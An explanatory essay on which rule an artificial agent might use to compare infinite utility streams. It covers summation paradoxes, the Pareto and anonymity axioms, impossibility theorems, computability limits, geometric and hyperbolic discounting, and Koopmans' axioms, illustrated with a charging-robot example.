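# Which Rule for Comparing Infinite Utility Streams Should an Artificial Agent Adopt?

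## What infinite utility streams are and why an agent must compare them

A utility stream is an endless sequence of numbers, each giving the value obtained at one time step. A step can be a second or a lifetime, and "utility" means only value on some numerical scale. Economists use these streams to compare policies that affect every later generation. Philosophers use them to ask whether one unending world is better than another, and computer scientists use them to describe machines that repeatedly act and collect rewards with no fixed stopping point.

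An agent can compare two finite sequences of utilities by adding up each one and choosing the one with the larger total. The total of an infinite stream is often infinite or does not exist, so people have proposed several rival rules to replace addition. An artificial agent that may run indefinitely needs one of these rules, or a good reason not to use any.

### Why adding everything up fails

The basic tool is the partial sum, the total of a stream up to some finite step T. The partial sums of (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, .... They approach 1, so the series converges to a sum of 1. A series diverges when its partial sums don't approach a finite number. After T steps, the partial sum of (1,1,1,...) is T and that of (2,2,2,...) is 2T. Both grow without bound, so by the usual convention both series sum to +∞.

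Ranking by totals therefore makes the two streams equally good, although the second provides twice as much utility at every step. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, attributes this problem to the extended real numbers, which contain only one positive infinity and so make all infinitely valuable things equal. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call this method "naive" and think nearly everyone would reject its ranking in a case like this one.

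Adding a finite amount to an infinite total does not change the total. If the world already contains infinite value, neither saving a life nor taking one changes the total. A theory that judges acts by total value is then indifferent between causing a catastrophe and preventing it, a problem Bostrom (2011) calls "infinitarian paralysis" in *Infinite Ethics*. If the world contains both infinite good and infinite bad, the total is undefined.

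### From choices to streams

A robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends serving customers. Its battery lasts one step and takes one step to recharge. This is a small Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in which the present state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. The states are "charged" and "empty", and the actions are "serve" and "recharge". A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation. "Serve when charged, recharge when empty" is a stationary policy, since it depends only on the present state. Variants of the robot produce five streams that can be used to test any rule.

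| Stream | Robot | Partial sum at step T |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,...) | on mains power from the start | T |
| (2,2,2,...) | a model twice as fast, on mains power | 2T |
| (0,1,1,...) | on mains power after one step spent plugging in | T − 1 |
| (1,0,1,0,...) | on battery, charged at the start | T/2, rounded up |
| (0,1,0,1,...) | on battery, empty at the start | T/2, rounded down |

All five totals are infinite. The two battery streams are the hardest pair to compare. Subtracting the second from the first gives differences of 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., with partial sums of 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., so the charged robot repeatedly takes the lead and then falls back to a tie. Also, delaying (1,1,1,...) by one step gives (0,1,1,...), and delaying (1,0,1,0,...) by one step gives (0,1,0,1,...).

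The robot has only two states and two actions, and its reward stream is infinite only because it keeps acting forever. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, studies the reward streams that stationary policies generate in cases like this, where states and actions are finite in number and later rewards are not discounted. If outcomes are random, for example because recharging fails one time in ten, a policy yields a probability distribution over streams. Averaging the reward at each step reduces that distribution to a single stream of expected rewards, but whether an agent should rank gambles by those averages is a separate question.

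### Requirements on a ranking

Economists usually list conditions that a ranking ought to meet and then ask which rules meet them. They nearly always assume transitivity, which means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Five other conditions recur, and the statements of them below follow Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, and the survey by Lauwers (2014), *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*.

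- Strong Pareto: a stream that is nowhere lower and somewhere higher than another is better. So (1,1,1,...) beats (0,1,1,...).
- Finite anonymity: swapping the values of two time steps leaves a stream equally good. So (0,1,1,1,...) is exactly as good as (1,0,1,1,...).
- Stationarity: putting the same first value in front of two streams does not change their ranking. If (2,2,2,...) beats (1,1,1,...), then (5,2,2,2,...) beats (5,1,1,1,...).
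- Additivity: adding the same stream to both sides does not change the ranking, so only the differences matter. Comparing (2,2,2,...) with (1,1,1,...) is the same problem as comparing (1,1,1,...) with (0,0,0,...).
- Completeness: the ranking compares every pair. A rule that gives no verdict on (1,0,1,0,...) against (0,1,0,1,...) is incomplete.

Leaving two streams unranked is different from ranking them as equally good. If two streams are equally good, then under Strong Pareto even the slightest improvement to one makes it better than the other, but if they are unranked, the improved stream may still be unranked against the other.

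Finite anonymity does not settle the battery pair, since turning one stream into the other takes infinitely many swaps. Jonsson and Voorneveld report an observation by earlier authors that a tie would violate either Strong Pareto or stationarity, although some economists have argued for a tie because each stream is an endless half-and-half mixture of ones and zeros. Suppose (1,0,1,0,...) ties with (0,1,0,1,...). Putting a 0 in front of both gives (0,1,0,1,...) and (0,0,1,0,1,...), which must also tie by stationarity. By transitivity, (1,0,1,0,...) then ties with (0,0,1,0,1,...). But these two streams differ only at the first step, where the former has 1 and the latter has 0, so the former must rank strictly higher under Strong Pareto. Ranking (0,1,0,1,...) strictly above (1,0,1,0,...) leads to the same contradiction. Anyone who keeps Strong Pareto, stationarity and transitivity must therefore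 rank (1,0,1,0,...) higher or leave the pair unranked.

Of the items on the list, completeness requires giving up the most. Lauwers explains that no explicitly constructible rule combines it with both Strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

### Why a finite machine still meets the problem

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists tasks that continue indefinitely, alongside tasks with a set number of steps and tasks that end on reaching a terminal state. A designer could fix a horizon for the indefinite tasks too, since real robots wear out. But an agent that counts only the first 1,000 steps is indifferent between a future that goes well forever and one that goes equally well until step 1,000 and then collapses. The agent should not ignore that collapse just because the designer picked a convenient horizon.

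The problem remains even if an endless future is unlikely. If its probability is one in a billion, the expected total is a billionth of infinity plus something finite, which is still infinite, and the same is true of every option that keeps the chance open. Tarsney and Wilkinson make this point about the mere possibility of an infinite future. An agent could assign that possibility a probability of exactly zero, but *On infinite ethics* gives the standard reply that an agent that starts from zero has ruled out ever getting evidence to the contrary.

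Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that when two options offer the same prospects at all but finitely many steps, an agent may compare only the steps that differ and ignore the rest. This plausibly covers most everyday choices. It does not cover the choices for which we most want a rule, those that affect long-run survival, because they change the odds at every later step.

The difficulty can also arise when every possible future is finite. If the hazard rate λ, the risk of ending per step given survival so far, is constant and known, the chance of lasting to time t is e^(−λt) and the expected lifetime is 1/λ. A rate of 0.005 gives an expected lifetime of 200 steps. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that weighting rewards by this survival chance is equivalent to using a fixed discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies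 a reward's weight for each step of delay. They also call a known, constant risk a strong assumption.

Now suppose the designer knows that the rate is constant but not how large it is, and spreads belief evenly over the interval (0, K]. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, averages the survival curves:

S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ e^(−λt) dλ = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

For large t, the exponential term approaches zero and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). The expected lifetime is the area under S(t) from zero to infinity. Once t reaches 1/K, the numerator is at least 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, so the area beyond that point is at least (0.63/K) times the integral of 1/t. That integral grows logarithmically without bound, so the expected lifetime is infinite. Averaging the lifetimes directly gives the same result, since the mean of 1/λ over (0, K] is (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ dλ/λ, which diverges because of the rates close to zero.

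If a robot's failure rate per step is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and K = 0.01, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 10%, against 0.7% if the rate were known to be the midpoint, 0.005. Its chance of surviving a million steps is one in 10,000, against practically zero for the known rate. The robot's expected lifetime is 288 steps if we count only the first thousand, 979 if we count the first million, and 1,670 if we count the first billion. Each further thousandfold extension adds about 691 steps, so the expected lifetime grows without limit. Every individual robot eventually fails, but a robot that earns 1 per step and a robot that earns 2 both have infinite expected totals. The designer therefore can't rank them by expected total, just as summing can't rank (1,1,1,...) and (2,2,2,...).

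The argument also works without an even spread. If belief about λ falls off exponentially with mean k, survival follows 1/(1 + kt), as Fedus and colleagues report, and the area under that curve is also infinite. But the argument does need belief that extends all the way down to zero. If the designer is certain that the rate exceeds one in a billion, the expected lifetime in the example drops to about 1,600 steps. Ord warns that infinite averages in general depend entirely on durations far beyond any data, where some unmodelled cause may cut off the tail. That is a fair reason to distrust the infinity as a forecast, but it is less help to someone choosing a decision rule, who would have to specify the floor or the cut-off with certainty and would get an answer that depends on that choice.

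The problem persists as a machine gains experience, because the longer it lasts, the more evidence it has that its failure rate is low. Similarly, according to *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general-purpose agent that learns by weighing up possible environments, comes to expect that it will live for ever, though it need not conclude that it is immortal.

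### Whose utility the numbers measure

Bostrom compares (2,2,2,...) with (1,1,1,...) twice, first as days in the life of one immortal person and then as the whole lives of infinitely many people. The stream of twos seems better on both readings, though the readings differ in other respects.

A single agent facing Pascal's wager, in which any chance of eternal bliss outweighs every earthly good, can answer that they do not want eternity infinitely much. Bostrom points out that someone who holds that a world's value is the sum of the value in it cannot give this answer. Order also matters, because partial sums presuppose an ordering. Days come one after another, whereas people arguably have no natural order. Successive generations are an intermediate case, since they are made up of people but arrive in sequence.

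The readings matter most for discounting. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save if it "goes on for ever". He refused to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, which he called "ethically indefensible" and attributed to weakness of imagination. His objection is strongest when the later enjoyments belong to other people, as they do in a nation that lasts forever. An agent that prefers its own reward sooner may be imprudent, but it wrongs nobody. A machine that manages a forest or a pension fund is in the nation's position, because its rewards represent the welfare of people who live at different times. Ramsey also assumed that no misfortune would destroy the savings, so he objected only to discounting enjoyments because they come later. His objection doesn't apply to an agent that gives less weight to later steps because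 it may not exist by then.

To get a finite quantity without discounting, Ramsey added up each plan's shortfall from the highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. The best plan is the one with the smallest total. If Bliss is 2, the stream (1, 1.5, 1.75, ...) falls short by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. This method works only for streams that approach Bliss fast enough. With Bliss still at 2, the streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 1, 1, ...) both fall short by an infinite amount, so their totals can't rank them. Giving future enjoyment equal weight also calls for a high rate of saving. In Ramsey's own illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it, a rate he admitted was far above what anyone would normally suggest.

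### What "should" means here

Lauwers quotes the economists Dasgupta and Heal as saying that one may revise ethical norms in the light of their implications, and £300 out of £500 is the sort of implication they had in mind. So a rule must first produce acceptable rankings, in the worked examples as well as in the axioms. Second, an artificial agent has finite memory and time, so it must be able to compute the ranking or learn it from experience, and then act on it without contradicting itself. Third, the rule must work under risk, because an agent almost never chooses between two certain streams. A rule that ranks certain streams sensibly may still lead the agent to stake everything on a minute chance of an endless reward.

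## Why no explicit rule ranks every pair of streams

### Equal treatment and endless rearrangement

An agent that accepts Strong Pareto can't completely ignore the order of utilities in an infinite stream, even if it gives no time step special weight. Take (1,0,1,0,...) and change the 0 at step 2 to a 1. Under Strong Pareto, the new stream, (1,1,1,0,1,0,...), is better. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we can match the first 1 in each stream, then the second, and so on, and do the same with the zeros. The new stream is therefore a rearrangement of the original. An agent that is indifferent to every rearrangement must treat the two as equally good, which violates Strong Pareto.

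Lauwers gives a starker case. One stream endlessly repeats 99 ones followed by a zero, and another endlessly repeats a one followed by 99 zeros. Each is a rearrangement of the other, so the agent would be indifferent between succeeding 99% of the time and succeeding 1% of the time.

Nor does it help to weaken Strong Pareto so that a stream has to be higher at every step to count as better. Lauwers reports an example by the economists Fleurbaey and Michel, which in time order looks like this:

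x = (1, 3/2, 1/3, 7/4, 1/5, 11/6, ...)

y = (3/2, 7/4, 1, 11/6, 1/3, 15/8, ...)

In x, the values at odd steps fall towards 0 and the values at even steps rise towards 2. The stream y contains the same numbers in a different order but is higher than x at every step.

We must therefore give up indifference to all rearrangements, and most of the literature uses finite anonymity instead, which covers only finitely many swaps. Lauwers discusses an intermediate condition, indifference to rearrangements that shuffle values only within consecutive blocks of some fixed length. This is compatible with Strong Pareto, but it makes the two battery streams, (1,0,1,0,...) and (0,1,0,1,...), tie, which Strong Pareto and stationarity together rule out. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) uses a different kind of condition,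 that rearranging both streams in the same way does not change their ranking. Swapping steps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns each battery stream into the other, so under this condition neither can be strictly better. A rule that also satisfies Strong Pareto and stationarity must leave the pair unranked.

### No numerical score

Finite anonymity is a weaker demand, but it also conflicts with Strong Pareto if we want a complete ranking that meets further conditions such as continuity. Diamond (1965) proved the first theorem of this kind, for streams whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. As Lauwers states it, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough change to a stream can't overturn a strict ranking. The size of a change is the largest difference it makes to utility at any step.

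Continuity is the most doubtful premise. Lauwers calls it technical and points out that it depends on how we measure distance between streams. If we set the distance between any two different streams to 1, every ranking is continuous, so the condition rules out no ranking.

Basu and Mitra (2003) dropped the continuity requirement and asked only for a function W that assigns each stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. They proved that no such function satisfies both Strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if the only possible utilities are 0 and 1. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, reuse their method. Its simplest form is as follows.

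Suppose W exists. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 in some order as q₁, q₂, q₃, and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 at step n if qₙ < r and a 0 otherwise. Let z(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. By Strong Pareto, W(z(r)) > W(x(r)), so there is a gap between the two scores.

For any s larger than r, infinitely many rationals lie between r and s, so x(s) has all the ones of x(r) and infinitely many more. The stream z(r) has only one more 1 than x(r). If that extra 1 falls on a step where x(s) has a 0, we can swap it to a step where x(s) has a 1 and x(r) has a 0. By finite anonymity, the swap leaves the score of z(r) unchanged. After any needed swap, x(s) is at least as high as z(r) at every step and higher at some, so W(x(s)) > W(z(r)). The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r.

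Every real number between 0 and 1 thus has its own gap on the number line, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a rational number. But there are uncountably many real numbers between 0 and 1 and only countably many rationals, so W cannot exist.

An agent therefore cannot respect both conditions by computing a number for each option and picking the highest, which is the usual design. Some weaker, incomplete rules cannot be represented by such numbers either. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking criterion, which compares streams by their partial sums.

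A ranking without a score can still be complete and explicit. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2021) gives the example of the lexicographic order, which prefers whichever stream has the higher utility at the first step where the two differ. This order compares every pair and satisfies Strong Pareto, but it has no real-valued score when utilities can take any value between 0 and 1. It is also a poor rule for an agent, since it prefers (1,0,0,0,...) to (0,1,1,1,...).

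### A ranking that exists but has no description

Svensson (1980) proved that some complete ranking, not necessarily one given by a score, satisfies both Strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Zame (2007) sketches the proof in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* It starts with a partial ranking on which x beats y if reordering finitely many of x's terms can make x at least as high as y everywhere and higher somewhere. This ranking does not compare (1,0,1,0,...) with (0,1,0,1,...). The proof then uses Szpilrajn's lemma (1930), which states that any such partial ranking can be extended to a complete one.

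The lemma depends on the axiom of choice: given any family of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can state how it picks. A program cannot carry out the extension as a loop, even one that runs forever. Each pass would take an unranked pair, declare one of the two streams better, and add everything that follows by transitivity. This would reach only as many pairs as fit on an infinite list, and there are too many streams of zeros and ones to list. Zame explains that a weaker principle, the axiom of dependent choice, already allows an endless sequence of choices in which each depends on the one before, and that this is enough for nearly all of classical analysis and economics. Ranking the remaining pairs requires the full axiom, which yields a function from pairs of streams to verdicts but no code or specification for it.

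Svensson's proof doesn't supply code for the ranking, and no other proof could. Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured this in 2003, and Zame and Lauwers later proved it in different ways. Zame's argument for streams of zeros and ones is short enough to follow.

If two streams are generated by tossing a fair coin for every entry, and the event "the first stream is better" has a probability, then that probability must be 0 or 1. This follows from the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, because reordering finitely many entries of either stream never changes how the two compare. Both streams are generated the same way, so "the second stream is better" has the same probability. The two probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0, and a complete ranking must rank almost every pair as equally good.

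Now let w be a stream that ties with almost every other. Change the first entry of every other stream from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A random stream has the same distribution after this change, so almost every altered stream also ties with w. Some stream must therefore tie with w both before and after the change, and by transitivity it ties with its altered version. But the two differ only in their first entry, so Strong Pareto ranks one above the other. The supposition is therefore false, and the event has no probability at all.

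Sums, averages, limits, lower limits, and any verdict a program reaches by reading entries one after another always define events that do have probabilities, so no such formula or program can produce the ranking.

Zame also shows that the existence of the ranking can be neither proved nor refuted from the ordinary axioms of set theory with only dependent choice added. Even with the full axiom of choice, no ranking defined by a set-theoretic formula can be proved to meet the conditions. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, shows that a ranking that meets the conditions would yield a different irregular object: a collection of infinite sets of time steps such that every infinite set of time steps has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. The existence of such a collection also requires the axiom of choice.

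Zame's first theorem implied that any ranking that satisfies finite anonymity, however irregular, fails to rank almost all pairs strictly. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, disproved it with a small change to Svensson's construction. They put all finite reorderings of a stream into one class and extend the partial ranking so that no two classes tie. Two random streams almost never belong to the same class, so the resulting complete ranking is strict for almost every pair. In a correction to Zame's paper, they confirm that his other theorems stand, because the proofs of those theorems apply the faulty step only to events that have probabilities.

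The new ranking is no more usable than Svensson's, since it also comes from Szpilrajn's lemma. Zame's pessimistic claim remains true for rules that a designer can write down. If two streams come from coin tosses, an explicit rule that respects finite anonymity almost never ranks one strictly above the other. For rules based on partial sums, this is because the difference between the two running totals is a random walk, which keeps crossing zero forever, so neither total stays ahead for good.

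### What a program can decide

A machine can represent only the streams that some finite description generates, and those descriptions can be listed. An endless loop through all pairs on the list would therefore produce a complete ranking without the axiom of choice. However, how it ranked pairs such as the two battery streams would depend on the arbitrary order of the list. A worse problem is that each pass of the loop has to determine whether a pair is already ranked, and no program can do that reliably.

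For any computer program P, there is a stream that is 1 at the step where P halts and 0 everywhere else. A machine can compute the value at step t by running P for t steps and checking whether P has just halted. If P eventually halts, the stream contains a single 1, and under Strong Pareto it is strictly better than (0,0,0,...). If P never halts, the two streams are identical and so equally good. A procedure that always reported correctly whether P's stream was strictly better than (0,0,0,...) would therefore decide whether an arbitrary program halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

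This argument uses neither completeness nor finite anonymity, so it applies to every rule that satisfies Strong Pareto, including discounting.

No procedure can always pick a stream that is at least as good as the other, even if it may choose arbitrarily between equal streams. The example above doesn't show this, because an agent could always pick the stream that might contain a 1, but a similar example does. Let P be a program that prints either A or B if it halts. Stream A has a 1 at the halting step if P prints A, and stream B has a 1 there if P prints B. All other entries are 0. Suppose some procedure always picks a stream that is at least as good as the other. Let P run this procedure on the two streams and then print the letter of the stream that the procedure rejected. P halts, so the rejected stream contains a 1 and is strictly better.

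How much this matters depends on the rule. With a discount factor of 0.9 and utilities between 0 and 1, everything after step 100 adds at most 0.9¹⁰⁰/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.0003, to the total. A machine can compute any discounted total to any desired precision, so it can misrank two streams only when their totals are nearly equal. It can't estimate a long-run average this way, because any finite beginning is compatible with any later average. An agent using an undiscounted rule needs to know something about how its streams continue, for instance that they come from a Markov decision process with finitely many states.

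### How much sensitivity is attainable

No explicit rule satisfies Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and completeness together, so economists have asked how far they must weaken Strong Pareto before an explicit rule can satisfy all three. Under each weaker condition, a stream that is nowhere lower than another must be better if it is higher at enough steps. The conditions differ in what counts as enough.

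Some of them use the density of a set of steps, which is the fraction of the first T steps that belong to the set as T grows. This fraction may never settle, so the lower density is defined as its lower limit and the upper density as its upper limit. A set made of rapidly lengthening blocks can have lower density 0 and upper density 1. The table covers complete rankings that satisfy finite anonymity, and combines the results that Dubey and colleagues collected in 2021 with later ones.

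| Condition | Steps at which the better stream must be higher | Utility levels for which an explicit complete ranking exists |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | at least one | none, if there are two or more levels |
| Infinite Pareto | infinitely many | none, if there are two or more levels |
| Upper asymptotic Pareto | a set with positive upper density | none, if there are two or more levels |
| Lower asymptotic Pareto | a set with positive lower density | any finite number of levels |
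| Density-one Pareto | a set with density 1 | any finite number of levels |
| Almost weak Pareto | all but finitely many | any set that contains no copy of the integers |
| Weak Pareto | every step | any set that contains no copy of the integers |

Whether an explicit rule is possible depends on whether gains are judged by upper or lower density. Dubey and colleagues proved in 2020 that the impossibility persists even if a gain counts only when its upper density is 1. For lower density, a simple formula from Petri (2019) ranks streams by the lower limit of their average utility over the first T steps. This works when there are finitely many utility levels, because any two levels then differ by at least some fixed amount d, so a gain on a set of steps with lower density p raises this limit by at least p × d. With infinitely many levels, the gains can shrink towards nothing. The stream (1,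 1/2, 1/3, ...) is higher than (0, 0, 0, ...) at every step, yet the formula ranks them equal because both have a long-run average of 0.

A machine that stores utilities as 64-bit numbers has only finitely many utility levels, so it can use Petri's formula. However, the agent would then ignore gains that occur only on a set of steps with density zero. For example, it would be indifferent between (0,0,0,...) and a stream with a 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on and 0 elsewhere, even though the second stream contains infinitely many successes.

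Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, settled the case of almost weak Pareto, in which all but finitely many steps improve. A real-valued score that also satisfies finite anonymity exists exactly when the set of possible utilities contains no subset ordered like the integers, with no first or last member. Such a score therefore exists if the utilities are the whole numbers from 0 upwards, because any set of these has a lowest member, but not if they are the interval from 0 to 1, which contains ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, .... Where no score exists, every complete ranking that satisfies both conditions is as indescribable as Svensson's.

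For whole-number utilities, their score counts the steps at which each stream has utility 0, and the stream with fewer zeros ranks higher. If both counts are the same finite number, it compares the number of ones, then twos, and so on. If both counts are infinite at any stage, the streams tie. The rule is explicit, satisfies stationarity and is indifferent to every rearrangement, finite or infinite. It ranks (2,2,2,...) above (1,1,1,...), and (1,1,1,...) above (0,1,1,...), as it should. But it also ranks (1,1,1,...) above (0,100,100,100,...), because the latter contains a zero. Few designers would want an agent that refuses a single bad step no matter how large the permanent gain that follows. The rule also treats all streams with infinitely many zeros as equal, including the two that succeed 99% and 1% of the time.

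### The available concessions

An agent's designer can give up completeness, equal treatment of times, full sensitivity or explicitness.

Overtaking, catching-up and limit-discounted utilitarianism keep Strong Pareto and finite anonymity but give up completeness, leaving some pairs unranked, including almost all pairs of coin-toss streams. These missing rankings may matter little to an agent that compares expected rewards, because two endless series of fair coin tosses both become (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) and the agent can rank them as equal. Lauwers regards an incomplete ranking as the right starting point, since the choice of a rule is an ethical question that we shouldn't use non-constructive mathematics to settle.

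Discounting with a fixed factor gives up equal treatment. At a factor of 0.9, swapping the first two steps of (1,0,0,...) lowers its value from 1 to 0.9. In return, the agent gets a complete ranking, a numerical score and sensitivity to a gain at any step.

Average reward is insensitive to changes at finitely many steps, so it ranks (1,1,1,...) and (0,1,1,...) as equally good. Lauwers mentions a proposal to apply an insensitive rule first and then use a finer one to choose among the streams the first ranks highest. The second rule can break some ties, but by the theorems above, the combined rule can't satisfy Strong Pareto for every pair without losing completeness, finite anonymity or explicitness.

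Ranking streams by hyperreal values satisfies completeness, Strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but the ranking isn't explicit because it depends on an ultrafilter, a choice of which sets of time steps count as "large". For example, the lead of (1,0,1,0,...) over (0,1,0,1,...) in cumulative utility is 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., and its hyperreal value is 1 if the set of odd steps is large and 0 if the set of even steps is. A designer can stipulate the answer for this pair and for any finite number of others, but no finite list of stipulations settles every pair, and a machine can't use an ultrafilter that nobody can write down.

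## Discounting the future

Most learning agents that run indefinitely use a fixed discount factor δ. The stream (u₁, u₂, u₃, ...) then has the value

V = u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + δ³u₄ + ...

Economists call this geometric or exponential discounting. Samuelson proposed it in 1937. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) notes that he stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

If every reward lies between 0 and r_max, V is at most r_max(1 + δ + δ² + ...) = r_max/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no stream is worth more than 100. The five robot streams have these values:

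| Stream | Value at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| (2,2,2,...) | 200 |
| (1,1,1,...) | 100 |
| (0,1,1,...) | 99 |
| (1,0,1,0,...) | 50.25 |
| (0,1,0,1,...) | 49.75 |

Discounting settles even the battery pair, in favour of the robot that starts charged.

If rewards can grow without limit, their discounted total may be infinite. When the reward is multiplied by g at each step, its discounted value is multiplied by δg, so the total is finite only if g is below 1/δ, which is about 1.0101 here. A reward that starts at 1 and grows by 1% per step has a total of 10,000. At 2% the total is infinite, and the agent can't distinguish that stream from one with twice the reward at every step. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) discusses the same condition, that discounting must outpace growth in utility. Consumption can grow faster than this limit and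 still give a finite total. If utility is the square root of consumption, for example, 2% growth in consumption raises utility by just under 1% per step.

### Where impatience comes from

Must we assume a preference for earlier utility, or does it follow from something more basic? Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few conditions imply it without mentioning it. In the later version that Lauwers gives, a complete and transitive ranking of all bounded streams has to satisfy continuity, stationarity and three further conditions:

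- Sensitivity: changing only the first value sometimes makes a stream better.
- Independence: the ranking of alternatives for step 1, for steps 1 and 2, or for everything after step 1 does not depend on what the remaining steps contain.
- Monotonicity: a stream that is nowhere lower than another is at least as good.

Koopmans proved that any such ranking compares discounted sums, with some factor strictly between 0 and 1.

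The conditions require the agent to value an earlier gain more than a later one. Suppose instead that it doesn't care whether a gain arrives at step 1 or step 2. By stationarity, it doesn't care whether the gain arrives at step 2 or step 3 either, and so on, so the gain has the same worth c at every step. Sensitivity makes c greater than zero. Independence lets us add the gains, so a stream of n ones followed by zeros is worth nc more than a stream of zeros. By monotonicity, (1,1,1,...) is at least as good as all of these streams, however large n is, so its value would have to exceed every finite number. This contradicts continuity, which, together with the other conditions, gives every bounded stream a finite score.

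No axiom forces impatience by itself. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* singles out sensitivity, which stops a planner from ignoring one generation's loss because infinitely many others gain. Without it, an agent could rank streams by the lower limit of their utilities. That rule meets the other four conditions and shows no impatience, but it ignores anything that happens in a finite number of steps. Continuity matters just as much. Rules that compare partial sums can keep sensitivity, independence, stationarity and monotonicity while treating all steps equally, if we give up continuity and completeness. Since continuity is the most technical of the conditions, the theorem is weak evidence that an agent *ought* to be impatient. Koopmans did not take it as a case for impatience either, and admitted to an ethical preference for neutrality between generations.

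Bleichrodt and colleagues show that the original axioms also have the unintended effect of forcing utility to be bounded, because the axioms require a ranking of every possible stream. To avoid this, they rank only those streams whose sufficiently remote future has little effect on preference.

The axioms don't fix the value of δ, and small differences in it matter a lot. Lauwers reproduces a calculation of the future benefit needed to justify giving up one dollar now. If the benefit comes after 200 steps, it must be about $16 when δ is 0.9862 and $206 when δ is 0.9737. After 1,000 steps, the amounts are about $1.1 million and $372 billion.

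### How far ahead a discounting agent looks

With δ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.366, and a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. The weights add up to 1/(1 − δ) = 100. This number is the effective horizon, because an agent that counted the first 100 steps in full and ignored the rest would assign the same total weight. The weights actually decline gradually, so the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total and the first 1,000 carry 99.996%.

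The horizon is very sensitive to δ. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising δ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward by more than 10%. The horizon also depends on the length of a step. If a robot with a δ of 0.990 starts making decisions twice as often, it needs a δ of about 0.995 to keep the same horizon in seconds.

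Discounting leads to what the economist Chichilnisky calls a "dictatorship of the present". If one stream ranks above another, there is some step after which no changes to the two streams can reverse the ranking. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor δ is 0.99, and the first stream leads by 1 in discounted value. Everything after step T is worth at most 100 × 0.99ᵀ in each stream, so changing both streams after T can shift the difference by at most 200 × 0.99ᵀ, which is less than 1 from T = 528 on. The agent would therefore still choose the first stream even if every later utility were changed to 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

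Lauwers gives an example with a forest. If each generation cuts moderately, every generation gets 0.25 forever. Alternatively, n generations hold back and get 0.1 each, the next n cut at the maximum rate and get 1 each, and then the forest is gone and everyone afterwards gets 0. With the discount weights scaled to add up to 1, the moderate plan is worth 0.25. The destructive plan is worth 0.1 + 0.9b − b², where b is δⁿ and δ is the discount factor, which peaks at 0.3025 when b is 0.45. At δ = 0.99 the best choice is n = 79, so the forest disappears after 158 generations. Raising δ to 0.999 raises the best n to 798, so a more patient agent lets the forest grow for longer but still destroys it.

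Lauwers also describes a rule by Asheim and Mitra that favors saving the forest. It works like discounting, except that it gives no weight to a step that is better off than its own future. On the destructive plan the future ends in zeros, so the last good generation gets no weight, nor does the one before it, and so on back to the first, and the whole stream scores 0. The rule has a serious drawback for a machine that is certain to stop eventually and whose utilities are never negative. Every stream such a machine can produce ends in zeros and scores 0, so the rule gives it no reason to prefer one to another.

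### Sticking to a plan

Weights can also fall non-geometrically with delay. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). An agent using it prefers 10 now to 15 one step later, since 15 × 1/2 is only 7.5. If both rewards are ten steps further off, the preference reverses, because the 10 is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and the 15 is worth 15/12, or 1.25. So the agent plans to wait for the 15 but takes the 10 when the time comes. Similarly, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 once the 30 days have passed.

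Others can exploit a machine whose preference reverses in this way. If it starts with a claim to the 10, it will pay a small fee to exchange it for the 15, and ten steps later it will pay another to change back. It then has the claim it started with and has lost two fees.

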